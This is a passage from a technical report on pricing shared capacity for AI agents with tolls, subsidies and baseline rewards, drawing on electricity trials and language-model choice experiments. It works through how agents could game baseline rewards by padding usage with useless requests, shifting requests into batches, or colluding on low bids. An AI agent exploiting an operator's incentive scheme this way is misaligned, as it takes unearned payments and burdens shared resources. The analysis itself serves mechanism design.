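As before, a lump-sum payment or charge that balances the budget makes the toll and the reward the same scheme. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci rule this out by assuming that nobody pays an entry fee or receives compensation in advance, and that general taxes fund the rewards.

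Monitoring also affects the choice between a penalty and a bonus. A building contract that pays $100, less $9 if the work is late, is identical to one that pays $91, plus $9 if it is on time. But if the client can check only one job in ten, the penalty or bonus has to be $90 to have the same effect. A punctual builder then always receives $100 under the penalty contract, but either $91 or $181 under the bonus contract. With random checks, a bonus therefore puts the risk on people who comply, while a penalty puts it on people who violate. An operator that meters every request doesn't have this problem.

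For a metered resource, not knowing an agent's need is not in itself a reason to choose a subsidy over a toll. The case for rewards is much stronger when the penalty isn't a price. If an operator suspends every agent that exceeds 20 calls, an agent with a 40-call task can't pay to continue, however valuable the task is.

Rewards also suit cases where only a few agents can help. One agent may hold a cached result that hundreds of others are about to request, or may be able to release a reserved processor early. The operator doesn't know which agent that is, and fining all the others for not helping would make little sense.

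Nearly every agent can comply with most requests to save capacity, and many would have done so anyway. De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci point out that a reward for not hacking would mostly go to people who don't know how to hack. Likewise, few agents want a particular tool in a particular minute, so a payment to every agent that leaves it alone would mostly go to agents that weren't going to use it. The obvious remedy is to pay agents only for using less than they usually do.

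### Rewards counted from a baseline

The level of use from which the operator counts a reduction is called the baseline, b. If an agent's use is x, it receives

r × (b − x) when x is below b, and nothing otherwise,

where r is the reward per request saved. The operator can't observe what the agent would have used without the reward, so it normally estimates b from past use.

An operator that pays agents for sending fewer requests than a baseline also pays for random drops in demand. Suppose an agent sends either 80 or 120 requests each hour, at random with equal probability, and the operator uses one earlier hour as the baseline. In a quarter of cases, the baseline hour was busy and the reward hour is quiet, so the operator pays the agent for 40 requests it was never going to send. In the other cases, the agent gets nothing. On average, the operator pays for 10 requests an hour although the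 agent has changed nothing. Averaging the baseline over many hours doesn't help in this example. The baseline becomes 100, and the operator pays for 20 requests in half the hours, which is again 10 on average.

If the agent does cut its use by 10 requests an hour, its average payment under the single-hour baseline rises from 10r to 17.5r. The operator pays 17.5r for a cut of 10 requests, but the agent gains only 7.5r by making it. The other 2.5r is lost when the baseline hour was quiet and the reward hour is busy, because the agent is then above the baseline and earns nothing with or without the cut. A toll of r per request would save the agent the full 10r.

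If the operator also charged r for each request above the baseline, the lucky and unlucky cases would cancel out, and an agent would earn the full r for each request it saved. But this would not stop agents from raising the baseline on purpose.

Suppose an agent normally sends 100 requests an hour. The operator announces a ten-hour reward period that will start in ten hours. In each hour of the period, the agent will earn one credit for each request it stays below its hourly average from the ten hours before the period. The agent can manage with 80 requests an hour if it has a reason to. Before the period starts, it can also send 50 useless requests an hour, at a cost of 0.2 credits each.

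| Behaviour | Requests per hour before | Requests per hour during | Total over 20 hours | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No scheme | 100 | 100 | 2,000 | 0 |
| Honest saving | 100 | 80 | 1,800 | 200 |
| Padding, then saving | 150 | 80 | 2,300 | 700 |
| Padding without saving | 150 | 100 | 2,500 | 500 |

Padding costs the agent 100 credits and earns it 500. The agent that pads and saves puts 15% more load on the pool over the 20 hours than it would have without a scheme, and the operator pays 700 credits for this. A charge for use above the baseline wouldn't help, because padding the baseline would lower that charge too.

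In general, if the baseline covers n hours and the reward period lasts m hours, each extra request during the baseline hours earns r × m/n. Padding is profitable whenever a useless request costs less than that. A long baseline and a short reward period make padding less attractive, but they may not deter an agent on a flat-rate contract, whose extra requests cost it almost nothing. To pad its baseline, a household has to run appliances needlessly and pay for the electricity, while an agent only has to repeat a cheap query.

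Continually updating the baseline creates a different problem. If each hour serves as the baseline for the next, an agent that permanently cuts its use from 100 requests to 80 earns 20 credits only once. An agent that alternates between 150 and 50 earns 100 credits every second hour, although its average is still 100. It can do this without making useless requests, by holding back real ones and sending them in batches, which creates new surges in demand on the pool.

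Better statistics can reduce errors in the baseline but have not removed them. Utilities commonly average a household's use over its highest-use recent days and adjust for the weather. Todd, Cappers and colleagues report in *Spillover as a Cause of Bias in Baseline Evaluation Methods* that methods like this perform best among those in use but are still biased. The title suggests that part of the bias comes from spillover, where a scheme also changes what people do on ordinary days. An agent that learned to reuse stored results during reward periods might keep doing so afterwards, which would lower its baseline and hide part of the saving.

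### California's rebate for using 20% less

*Asymmetric Incentives in Subsidies* (Ito, 2015) provides the clearest field evidence on payments for savings that would have happened anyway. In 2005, California's three largest private utilities gave households 20% off their summer electricity bills if they used 20% less than in the summer of 2004. The utilities enrolled everyone whose account was open by a cutoff date in 2004, but didn't announce the programme until spring 2005. Households that opened accounts just before the cutoff should have been much like those that opened them just after, except that only the first group could earn the rebate. Ito compared Southern California Edison accounts opened within 90 days of the cutoff, before and after.

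In coastal areas the rebate had no effect on use. Inland, where summers are hotter and incomes lower, it reduced use by about 4%. The three utilities nevertheless paid rebates to about 8% of their residential customers, at a total cost of about $25 million.

Ordinary fluctuations can easily produce that many rebates. Ito found that, with no rebate programme, 14.3% of Edison's households cut their summer use by more than 20% from 2003 to 2004, when the summer was cooler, and 6.8% did so from 1999 to 2000, even though the summer of 2000 was warmer. Each kilowatt-hour saved because of the rebate cost 2.5 cents inland and 94.5 cents on the coast, or 17.5 cents overall.

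The all-or-nothing target weakened the incentive further. A household whose use would otherwise have risen to 110% of the previous summer's had to cut it by more than a quarter to earn anything. Most of the savings came from households already close to the target. Ito found no significant effect among those far from it, which fits the idea that they gave up.

Enrolment was automatic, so self-selection can't explain these results. Padding can't either, because the baseline summer was over before anyone knew about the rebate. Sensitivity explains some of the difference between regions, since the effect was larger where temperatures were higher and incomes lower. But the waste came from the baseline, which led the utilities to pay coastal households for savings the programme hadn't caused. Ito didn't test a higher price on a comparable group, so the claim that a price would have done better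 rests on the theory that a price gives every household a reason to save, however its use compares with last year's.

This problem should also arise with software agents, and may be worse. An agent sends nothing between tasks and hundreds of requests during one, so its use can easily fall by 20% for reasons unrelated to the reward. An operator can protect against padding by measuring the baseline over a period that ended before it announced the scheme, but this would work only once. If the operator repeats the scheme with a newer baseline, agents will expect it and can pad their use beforehand.

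### Peak prices against peak rebates

A trial in Washington, DC, tested a charge and a reward of similar size. According to eMeter's *PowerCentsDC Program Final Report* (2010), nearly 900 households took part between July 2008 and October 2009. The organisers offered randomly chosen households a single preassigned plan each, and about 6.6% accepted. Some participants paid about 75 cents per kilowatt-hour during critical peaks, about 60 hours a year, and slightly less than the standard price at other times. Others kept the standard price of about 11 cents and received about 75 cents for each kilowatt-hour they saved below a baseline during the same peak hours. A third group paid hourly market prices. The economist Frank Wolak analysed the results by comparing participants with about 400 randomly chosen non-participants.

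| Reduction in use during critical peaks | Peak price | Peak rebate |
|---|---|---|
| Summer, all households | 34% | 13% |
| Winter, all households | 13% | 5% |
| Summer, no smart thermostat | 29% | 11% |
| Summer, with smart thermostat | 49% | 17% |

The two thermostat rows are for households without all-electric heating.

The rebate was the larger incentive for a household whose use was below the baseline. Saving a kilowatt-hour under the peak price avoided a charge of 75 cents. Under the rebate, the household received 75 cents and avoided the standard charge of 11 cents, so it gained about 86 cents. Rebate households also saved more on their bills, 5% on average compared with 2%, although they reduced their peak use by much less.

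The baseline can explain at least part of this gap. On a hot day, a household may cut back and still use more than its baseline, so it earns no rebate. People may also react more strongly to a possible loss than to an equal gain. Self-selection may matter too, because the households that accept a very high peak price may be those that can most easily cut back. Making the offers at random doesn't rule this out, because the study measured only the households that accepted. Households on the price plan made much larger reductions, but the trial doesn't show how much of the difference each cause produced.

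The gap between the plans was even wider among households with thermostats that automatically reduced air conditioning during critical peaks, so forgetting to respond is unlikely to be the main reason the rebate did worse. This suggests that a reward may still be less effective than a charge when an operator's agents respond automatically.

Rebates have done better elsewhere. *How Do Consumers Respond to Price Complexity?* (Jacobsen and Stewart, 2021) reports a trial of about 3,500 households, run with a utility in the western United States, that began in the summer of 2016. The utility assigned each invited household to one plan and secretly decided at random whether to enrol it or turn it away if it volunteered. For each plan, the households enrolled and those turned away were therefore all volunteers, which removes the bias from comparing volunteers with everyone else.

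A peak rebate alone cut electricity use during summer events by 19%. When the utility combined the rebate with time-of-day prices, use fell by only about 5%, even though the reward for saving during an event was nearly the same. Jacobsen and Stewart think the combination was too complicated. Customers on the combined plan understood their prices less well, and the value of saving a kilowatt-hour changed four to six times on an event day instead of twice.

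No group in this trial faced a peak price without a rebate, so the trial can't show whether peak prices or rebates work better. It does show that rebates can have a larger effect than the 13% in Washington, and that the way an operator presents a payment can matter more than its size. Software can easily track six price changes a day, but that doesn't mean a language model will give them the right weight.

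### Who volunteers

Self-selection is also a problem for charges. Borenstein (2012), in *Effective and Equitable Adoption of Opt-In Residential Dynamic Electricity Pricing*, calculated what households served by California's two largest utilities would pay under a plan with high critical-peak prices and lower prices at other times. About 63% of one utility's customers and 64% of the other's were "structural winners", who would save money without changing their usage because they already used relatively little at peak times.

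If the volunteers are mainly structural winners, their low peak use doesn't show whether the price had any effect. When structural winners leave the standard tariff, the customers who stay also lose their subsidy. Borenstein estimates that the price for those customers would rise by about 3% if a random half of the structural winners left, and by slightly less than 9% if all of them did.

Vendors would likely choose the same way as households, and probably more carefully, because they have complete logs of their own use. A vendor whose agents run at night would be the first to accept a busy-hour toll in return for a lower price at other times. It would also gladly accept a reward for low daytime use if the operator measured use against a common baseline, such as the average of all vendors. If an operator let vendors choose between a toll and a reward and then compared their load, the difference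 would mostly reflect which vendors had chosen each scheme, rather than the scheme's effect. Unlike most utilities, the operator can often avoid this problem by writing one scheme into its terms of service and applying it to everyone.

### Drivers and a shared route

Evidence from roads is less direct. The Dutch Spitsmijden trials, which began in 2006, paid commuters to stay off busy roads during rush hour. The trials had no matching group of drivers who paid a charge, so their results can't be used to separate the effect of a reward from that of a penalty. The participants had also volunteered for a scheme in which they could only gain.

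*Persuade or Price?* (Lu, 2025) reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of five people chose repeatedly between a shared resource that lost value as more of them used it and an alternative of uncertain value. When the alternative was poor, a charge reduced the average number of people using the shared resource from two to about 1.4. Lu takes one user as the target because the players behaved as if they didn't know how good the alternative was, so the charge achieved about 60% of the intended change. Private recommendations did worse. People followed about three quarters of them, but use rose from 1.7 to 2.5 because some who were told to stay away gambled that the others would obey.

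Lu didn't test a reward, but the experiment is still useful to an operator because the charge reduced crowding without a baseline or any knowledge of a player's usual behaviour. Lu also cites a 2016 public goods experiment by Cason and Gangadharan, in which taxes and subsidies both worked but distributed the money differently. That fits the view that the big differences in the field come from baselines and enrolment rather than from rewards themselves.

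### A fixed credit instead of a baseline

Some electricity suppliers now offer a reward that needs no baseline. In California, Clean Power Alliance's *Peak Management Pricing (PMP)* plan automatically gives customers bill credits every month from June to September. In exchange, customers pay a surcharge on the electricity they use between 4 and 9 p.m. on up to 15 event days a year, with at least 24 hours' notice. *What is Critical Peak Pricing (CPP)?* describes a similar exchange at Southern California Edison, the utility in Ito's main comparison, with four months of summer credits. Customers experience the credits as a reward, but during an event they save money only by avoiding the surcharge.

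This is a toll with a lump-sum rebate. For the agent that normally sends 100 requests an hour, the operator could set a fixed credit of 1,000 for the ten-hour period and charge one credit per request.

| Requests per hour during the period | Fixed credit | Toll | Net payment to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 1,000 | 800 | +200 |
| 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 120 | 1,000 | 1,200 | −200 |

An honest agent that cuts its use to 80 earns the same 200 credits as under the baseline reward. Sending useless requests before the period earns nothing, and each request during the period costs one credit, whether the agent is above or below its usual level. Chance fluctuations in use earn an agent credits in quiet periods and lose it credits in busy ones, so on average the operator pays nothing for them.

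The operator still has to decide how large the credit should be. If it gives every account 1,000 credits, an agent whose task really needs 200 requests an hour loses 1,000 credits through no fault of its own, the unfairness that worried De Geest and Dari-Mattiacci. Equal credits also bring back the problem of idle accounts. If the operator instead gives larger credits to agents that used more last month, they have a reason to pad their usage again. It can avoid both the unfairness and the padding only with a measure of need that agents can't easily change, such as the capacity a vendor bought under its contract. Without such a measure, it has to accept either some unfairness to agents with heavy tasks or some padding.

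## Measuring how AI agents respond to prices, rewards and penalties

The formulas for unknown sensitivity need the lowest and highest plausible sensitivities, S_L and S_U. Researchers do not seem to have measured either for agents that trade delay against credits. The nearest evidence comes from shopping experiments, in which language models trade money against quality, and from experiments in which researchers promise models rewards or threaten them with penalties.

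### Hotel bookings by 28 models

*PriceBench* (Kireyev, 2026) tested 28 language models from eight providers on booking hotel rooms. Each of the 3,600 tasks listed two or three rooms at real New York hotels, with the price, star rating, guest review score and other details, and required a single-letter answer. The prompt gave no budget or preferences.

Kireyev then fitted a logit model to each language model's choices between two rooms. It assumes that

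log(chance of A / chance of B) = c + w₁ × (difference in log price) + w₂ × (difference in review score) + …

The weights w₁ and w₂ measure how strongly each difference affects the choice, and c measures any tendency to pick the first option. Kireyev presented every task in two orders to separate that tendency from real preferences.

Kireyev excluded five models because they picked the room listed first at least 88% of the time, whatever it offered. Two more compared the rooms but hardly responded to price. All seven were small, with at most 8 billion parameters. Among the other 21, the weight on log price ranged from −7.02 for GPT-5.4 to −0.40 for Qwen3 30B-A3B. If one of two otherwise identical rooms costs 10% more, a model with GPT-5.4's weight chooses the more expensive one 34% of the time, compared with 49% for a model with Qwen3's weight.

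These weights depend on how consistently a model chooses as well as on its sensitivities, so they can't be used as sensitivities directly. Suppose two agents both treat one credit as worth two seconds of delay, so both have s = 2. The first chooses consistently and has logit weights of −1.5 per second and −3 per credit. The second is erratic and has weights of −0.25 and −0.5. If one option is a credit cheaper and otherwise equal, the consistent agent picks it 95% of the time and the erratic agent 62%. Their price weights differ by a factor of six, but dividing each agent's price weight by its delay weight gives 2 for both, because erratic choice shrinks both weights by the same factor.

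Kireyev used a ratio of this kind to calculate how much each model would pay for one more point on the ten-point review scale, for a room that costs about $250. Among the 20 models with precise enough weights, the amount ranged from $68 (Gemma2 9B) to $1,071 (Phi-4 Mini), a 16-fold difference (95% confidence interval: 11.7 to 23.7). A model that would pay more for quality is less sensitive to price. The weights on price also vary about 17-fold, but with different models at the extremes. Willingness to pay was unrelated to consistency.

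More capable models chose more consistently, but capability did not predict how much they would pay for the extra point. Within one family, GPT-5.4 would pay $107, GPT-5.4 Mini $222 and GPT-5.4 Nano $500. A vendor that switches its agent to a smaller model in the same family to save money could therefore make it much less responsive to tolls.

The prompt can matter almost as much as the model. Kireyev retested six models with different prompts. A sentence describing the client raised Gemma2 9B's figure from $70 to $215, and asking Phi-4 Mini to reason before answering lowered its figure from $1,020 to $147. The models' ranking stayed mostly the same even though the dollar amounts changed.

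The theory also assumes that every extra credit counts the same. That assumption fitted ten of the 21 models best. Ten others responded to proportional changes, so an extra $10 mattered much more for a $50 room than for a $500 room, and one model was a tie. Large tolls may not cancel differences in sensitivity among agents that respond proportionally. Once tolls are much larger than any other charge, multiplying them all by ten leaves their ratios unchanged, so these agents would give them no more weight against delay than before.

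Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma3 4B were indifferent to price up to about $200. GPT-5.4 Nano preferred rooms priced slightly above the cheapest level, as if a higher price signalled quality. An agent that interprets prices this way might treat a toll on endpoint A as a sign that A is better.

### What other shopping experiments found

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, had Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each choose one of eight products in a mock online shop. The researchers randomly varied the products' prices, ratings and positions. The models' weights on log price ranged from −1.61 to −2.19, and the ratio of their weight on ratings to their weight on price differed by only a factor of about two. Three models are too few to establish a range, but the spread may be much smaller in a pool that admits only a few leading models than in one open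 to any model.

In the same study, when one of several otherwise identical products was 1% cheaper, Claude Sonnet 3.5 failed to choose it more than 63% of the time and GPT-4o 25% of the time. These failures were much rarer when the discount was 10%. Subsidies that refund nearly all delay would probably fail with such agents, because the remaining differences between options would be small.

In other experiments, which option was cheaper affected models' choices more than the size of the price gap. Cherep, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, gave 17 models a choice between two products on separate web pages. When the ratings could differ, being cheaper raised a product's chance of being chosen by 15 to 34 percentage points in 13 of the models. When the ratings were equal, the effect reached 93 points for Llama 4 Maverick and 76 points for GPT-5. In a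 separate test that varied the price gap for six models, even a doubled price had only a modest effect.

One sentence about the user was enough to reorder these priorities. The models chose mainly on price and largely ignored other differences when the prompt mentioned a tight budget, and chose mainly on ratings when it said the user valued highly rated products. The theory describes an agent that weighs delay against payment, but the agents Cherep and colleagues describe come closer to deciding on whichever single attribute the prompt emphasizes. A change of prompt could therefore move an agent's sensitivity to price from one extreme to the other.

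Human data are a poor substitute for measuring the agents. Cherep and colleagues gave 30 people the same choices as the models, without equalising the ratings, and a lower price raised a product's chance of being chosen by only 9.4 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. Kireyev compared the hotel results with published estimates for human guests, most of which valued an extra review point at between $0 and $61. Every model paid more than $61, though the human studies measured slightly different things.

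In two other studies, the models' responses to price look much more like those of human shoppers. Allouah and colleagues found that a 1% price rise cut purchases of a product by about 1.6% to 2.2%, which is similar to estimates for humans. Kim, Baek and Lee (2026), in *Seeing Like a Shopper*, tested newer models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, in a simulated supermarket. They gave each model the profile of a real household and a budget, and found that a 1% price rise cut purchases by about 1.1%, which is within the range measured in real shops. But this figure is an average over a mixture of three models, so it doesn't show how much responses varied.

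### A spread of 16 in the formulas

None of these experiments offered an agent faster service for more money, so this example assumes, only for illustration, that agents differ as much in how they value delay as the *PriceBench* models differ in how they value hotel reviews. A spread of 16 means S_L = 0.25 and S_U = 4 in suitable units. The table gives the worst-case ratios for linear delays at this spread and some others, under the conditions of the earlier formulas.

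| Spread | Where the figure comes from | Best subsidy, any β | Best toll, β = 1 | Best toll, β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1 | Three models on a mock shop page | 1.042 | 1.011 | 1.000 |
| 4.7 | GPT-5.4 and its smaller siblings | 1.140 | 1.045 | 1.002 |
| 16 | 20 models in *PriceBench* | 1.260 | 1.120 | 1.008 |
| 23.7 | Upper end of the confidence interval | 1.282 | 1.145 | 1.012 |

With a spread of 16, the best subsidy removes less than a quarter of the possible excess delay, while the simple marginal-cost toll removes almost two thirds. The toll has the better guarantee whenever the operator can charge more than a quarter of a resource's delay (β above 1/S_U = 0.25). An operator that admits only agents from one model family would lose much less by using a subsidy.

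Large tolls at both endpoints work even for agents that respond only to price. Suppose every agent in the two-endpoint pool is instructed to minimise spending and ignores delay completely. Either a subsidy of 0.4 at B or a toll of f at A then sends all of them to B, and the ratio is 1.333. With tolls of 10f at A and 4.4 at B, the agents spread out until the tolls are equal, at a share of 0.44 for A, and the ratio is 1.005.

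Seven of Kireyev's 28 models ignored price, so no toll or subsidy would work on them. Such agents may send more or less than a quarter of the requests in a real pool. The five that follow list order will split almost evenly between the endpoints, without any payment, if the operator has the gateway list B first in half of its replies.

### Promised rewards and threatened losses

In the theory, a toll on A and an equal subsidy on B are the same incentive. Language models might respond to them differently, because they learned from human writing, in which rewards and penalties carry different associations.

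In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) tested how models respond to rewards and penalties by placing short sentences before a task. One read "Successfully completing this task will earn you a $1000 reward". In others, they threatened the model with a loss of money or a punishment, or told it that its effort was pointless. They tested five older models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on more than 1,300 tasks, which included writing code and counting to a billion.

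Adding either a promise of money or a threat of punishment to one of two tasks made a model more likely to choose that task. The threat was meant to make the model try harder, so it differs from a charge for choosing the task. Still, an operator who announces a toll to keep agents away from a crowded endpoint should check that a prominent penalty warning doesn't attract them instead.

The sentences had less effect on the quality of the work. Telling a model that its effort was pointless made the answers worse, but promises and threats helped only some models on some measures. The threat of losing money raised effort and performance more than the promise of a gain in every model except Llama 3.1 8B. Another language model graded the answers, partly on how much effort they seemed to show. The threatened loss also made the answers longer, which can look like more effort.

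Tasks with exact answers give a clearer test of performance. In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers, decoding letters and counting zeros in a grid. Each model attempted each task 20 times under each prompt.

| Prompt | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No mention of payment | 68.5% |
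| No payment for performance | 68.1% |
| Bonus of $0.50 for each correct answer | 68.6% |
| Told to act as a human participant, no payment | 68.6% |
| Told to act as a human participant, with the bonus | 68.6% |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and 3,680 answers per prompt would have been enough to detect a large effect. Belotti and colleagues argue that a language model has no effort to adjust because its architecture fixes how much computation it does. That claim is too strong, since a model that writes out its reasoning can write more or less of it. The experiment left little room for such variation, because it capped each answer at 2,048 tokens and set reasoning effort to high where that setting was available.

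The two studies are compatible if payments affect which task a model chooses more than how well it performs it. Tolls and subsidies only need to affect the choice. But the money in both experiments was imaginary and no budget changed, so neither shows how an agent would respond to a charge that reduces its remaining credits.

Wording can also change a model's choice when the facts stay the same. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added a sentence to one of them, and raised its price until the models chose it only half the time. They call this price increase the sentence's price-equivalent. "9 out of 10 buyers keep it" had one of the largest price-equivalents in the study when the rival product carried the sentence "1 out of 10 buyers returns it". The two sentences describe the same return rate, one as a gain and the other as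 a loss. An operator may likewise get different responses by describing the same price difference as a discount or as a surcharge.

### When agents reward and punish each other

An operator could let agents discipline one another instead of setting the payments itself. Researchers study this with public goods games, in which each player decides how many tokens to put into a shared pot. The pot grows and every player receives an equal share, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping its tokens. An agent faces the same problem when it decides whether to leave capacity free for others.

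Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran 15-round games with seven agents each. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and chose between a group that allowed rewards and punishments and a group that did not. Agents that chose the first group received another 20 tokens to spend on rewards and punishments. Each token spent on a reward gave the target one token, and each token spent on a punishment took three from the target.

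All the models rewarded more often than they punished. They gave between 0 and 0.88 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 among people in the 2006 experiment on which the game was based. Under these rules, the group lost four tokens with each punishment but none with a reward, which only moved a token from one agent to another. The models' preference for rewards is therefore weak evidence that they avoid punishment as such.

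Some groups of models cooperated as well as people did. Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, compared with 18.3 for the human players, and nearly always joined the group with sanctions. Models trained to reason at length cooperated less. OpenAI's o1-mini contributed 5.4 tokens on average, and 69% of its contributions were five tokens or fewer.

Access to sanctions doesn't fully explain these differences. OpenAI's o3-mini at its medium reasoning setting always chose the group with sanctions but contributed only 11.1 tokens, while GPT-4o-mini chose that group just 59% of the time and contributed 14.9. All the models date from early 2025 or before, and two of the reasoning models played only one run each.

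*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) isolated the effect of punishment by comparing the same models with and without it. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, and each token in the pot returned 0.4 tokens to every member. When punishment was allowed, an agent could pay one token to take three from another. This option slightly lowered contributions in the last round at every model size, whereas in experiments with people it raises them by about 12 tokens.

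| Size of Qwen 2.5 model | Last-round contribution, no punishment | With punishment | Change | Punishment received per extra token contributed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 9.78 | 9.53 | −0.25 | 0.07 |
| 1.5B | 12.99 | 10.79 | −2.20 | 0.62 |
| 3B | 11.45 | 9.12 | −2.32 | −0.01 |
| 7B | 15.56 | 13.59 | −1.97 | 0.54 |
| 14B | 12.47 | 10.29 | −2.18 | 0.41 |
| 32B | 8.01 | 7.50 | −0.51 | −0.25 |

The last column suggests why punishment failed. At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment, so the penalties discouraged the contributions they were meant to encourage. At two other sizes, punishment was almost unrelated to contributions. Only the largest model mainly punished low contributors, but it still gained nothing from doing so. The agents were not retaliating, since the punishment an agent received in one round hardly predicted how much it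 gave in the next.

The result is poor evidence about tolls, because an operator's toll falls automatically on whoever uses the crowded resource, while these penalties often fell on the wrong agent. The result is a good reason not to let agents fine each other. Teo used a single family of small, older models, and the software recorded unreadable punishment decisions as zero, so the true amount was probably higher.

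Teo also tried four names for the same penalty: "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment". None consistently produced the highest contributions, but at a single model size the name could affect contributions more than the penalty itself did. The 14B model contributed 5.9 tokens in the last round with "points" in the prompt and 10.7 with "punishment". An operator can't assume that a mild word is safe, or that a word that works for one model will work for another.

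### Bidding for capacity

Some operators may prefer to let bids set the price. Under the Kelly mechanism, each agent submits a bid, pays it, and receives a share of the capacity in proportion to its bid. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* tested this mechanism with agents running on Google's Gemini Pro.

Suppose two agents each value the whole capacity at 2. If they bid x and y, the first agent gains 2x/(x + y) − x. In equilibrium, both bid 0.5, receive half the capacity and gain 0.5. If both bid 0.1 instead, each still receives half but gains 0.9, and the operator collects 0.2 instead of 1.

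When the researchers told the agents to maximise their gain in the current round only, repeated play led to the equilibrium. When they told the agents to maximise their total gain over a fixed number of rounds, the agents changed their actions only slowly. When the prompt didn't mention the number of rounds, the agents' behaviour became unstable.

In another version, the prompt explained that lower bids would help everyone, suggested a low bid as a signal, and told the agents to punish anyone who took advantage. The agents then lowered their bids together. One agent kept bidding 0.1 while the other bid 0.2, because its own gain had still risen from 0.50 to 0.57. The model can therefore carry out such a plan without talking to the other agent, but this test doesn't show that it would think of the plan unprompted. When agents could see only the combined bids, they did not reach the cooperative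 outcome, so an operator that uses bidding should avoid publishing individual bids.

Low bids do not harm the allocation when the agents value capacity equally. When their values differ, agents that settle on equal low bids still receive equal shares, even if one of them needs the capacity much more. The operator also loses information, because the price no longer rises with demand.

A toll that depends on load is harder to manipulate, because agents can lower it only by using the resource less, though they could still gain by doing so together. In the two-endpoint pool with a toll of f at A and s = 1, the agents' combined cost is f × 2f + (1 − f), which is lowest when only a quarter of the requests go to A. Total delay would then be 0.8125 instead of 0.75. If the operator returns the revenue in equal shares, the agents' combined cost equals the total delay, and they have no reason to send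 less than half of the requests to A.

### A protocol for measuring an operator's own agents

An operator can measure sensitivity directly by offering its agents faster service at a higher price. An agent that will pay up to 5 credits to save 10 seconds has a sensitivity of 10/5 = 2 seconds per credit.

The method of Buecheler and colleagues adapts well to this purpose. They tested eight price levels on six pairs of products, with 24 answers per combination, or 1,152 per sentence. Varying the price is necessary because choices at a single price can hide large differences. Among sentences that drew at least 95% of choices at equal prices, the price-equivalents ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. An operator could proceed as follows.

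1. Test each agent as its vendor deploys it, with the same model, instructions, tools and budget. Deduct real credits during ordinary work, so that the agent has no reason to treat the offer as a hypothetical question and the vendor pays for any attempt to distort the results.
2. Offer a fast and a slow endpoint and raise the price of the fast one in steps, from zero until the agent rarely chooses it. Repeat this for short and long delays. If s changes a lot with the size of the delay or the price, the agent doesn't follow the linear cost formula.
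3. Show the fast endpoint first in exactly half the trials, and swap the endpoints' names equally often. An agent that always picks the first option will then choose each endpoint half the time, which looks like indifference. Checking each order separately exposes the habit.
4. Include some offers in which one endpoint is both faster and cheaper. An agent that often refuses the better endpoint isn't reading the offer properly.
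5. Repeat the trials with the same price difference presented as a toll, a subsidy or a mixture, and under different names.
6. Repeat them when the task is urgent and when the agent's budget is nearly empty.

The fifth step tests whether agents respond differently to rewards and penalties. In the table below, the fast endpoint always costs 4 credits more than the slow one, so an agent that follows the theory would make the same choice every time.

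| Version | Fast endpoint | Slow endpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Toll | Pay 4 | Free |
| Subsidy | Free | Receive 4 |
| Mixture | Pay 2 | Receive 2 |
| Toll on both | Pay 14 | Pay 10 |

If an agent's measured sensitivity is 1 in the subsidy version and 2 in the toll version, that one agent's sensitivity varies by a factor of 2 between the schemes. To choose between them, the operator should use the range it measured under each scheme instead of assuming a common range. An agent that responds to proportions will probably react less to the last version, because 14 is only 40% more than 10.

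To estimate s from all the trials together, the operator can fit the same kind of model as Kireyev:

log(chance of fast / chance of slow) = c + u × (seconds saved) − v × (extra credits).

The sensitivity is s = v/u, and c measures the agent's preference for the endpoint that comes first (coded as +c when the fast endpoint is first and −c when it is second). If u = 0.3 and v = 0.6, then s = 2 seconds per credit. An agent ignores price when v is close to zero, and it ignores delay when u is close to zero, in which case v/u is meaningless. The operator should count these two kinds of agent separately, weighted by how many requests they send.

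The range of estimates across many agents will be wider than the true range, because some agents end up at the extremes by chance. Measuring those agents again and using only the new results removes most of this error. The operator should then widen the range somewhat to allow for agents it hasn't tested.

Suppose the final range is from 0.5 to 8 seconds per credit, a spread of 16. The best multiple of the marginal-cost toll is then 1/√(0.5 × 8), or half a credit per second of delay. If one more request makes the others wait 6 seconds longer in total, its toll is 3 credits.

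These measurements go out of date quickly. Allouah and colleagues found that the official release of Gemini 2.5 Flash bought noticeably different products from the preview version it replaced, and favoured the top row of the page rather than the bottom row. A vendor can change its model or prompt without telling the operator, so the operator should repeat a small set of trials regularly and after every announced update.

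## Using rewards and penalties to train the agents

An operator that trains its own agents can change what they try to achieve instead of charging them for each request later. In reinforcement learning, an agent attempts tasks many times, each attempt (an episode) earns a score, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. Reward shaping adds terms to the score to guide the agent. These can include a penalty for using a crowded endpoint or a bonus for avoiding it.

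Training the agents with points removes two of the earlier difficulties. Points cost nothing, so no budget limits a subsidy. The designer also decides how many points a unit of delay is worth, so it sets the agent's sensitivity to delay instead of guessing it. But the designer still may not know which tasks need the crowded resource, and the agent has to learn by trial and error what earns points.

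### When a constant changes nothing

If every episode lasts T steps, adding k points per step adds kT to every score. Like a lump-sum rebate, this doesn't change which choice is best.

A common way to train language models, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), cancels constants automatically. The model attempts the same task several times, and training compares each score r with the group's mean m and standard deviation σ:

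advantage = (r − m)/σ.

A positive advantage makes the choices in that attempt more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely. Now replace every score r with ar + b, where a is positive. The mean becomes am + b and the standard deviation aσ, so the new advantage is

(ar + b − am − b)/(aσ) = (r − m)/σ.

Both a and b have dropped out, as *MO-GRPO* (2025) shows with the same algebra.

Suppose a model attempts a task four times in the two-endpoint pool, twice through A and twice through B. All four attempts succeed and earn 1 point each. If we leave out delay, the scores are as follows.

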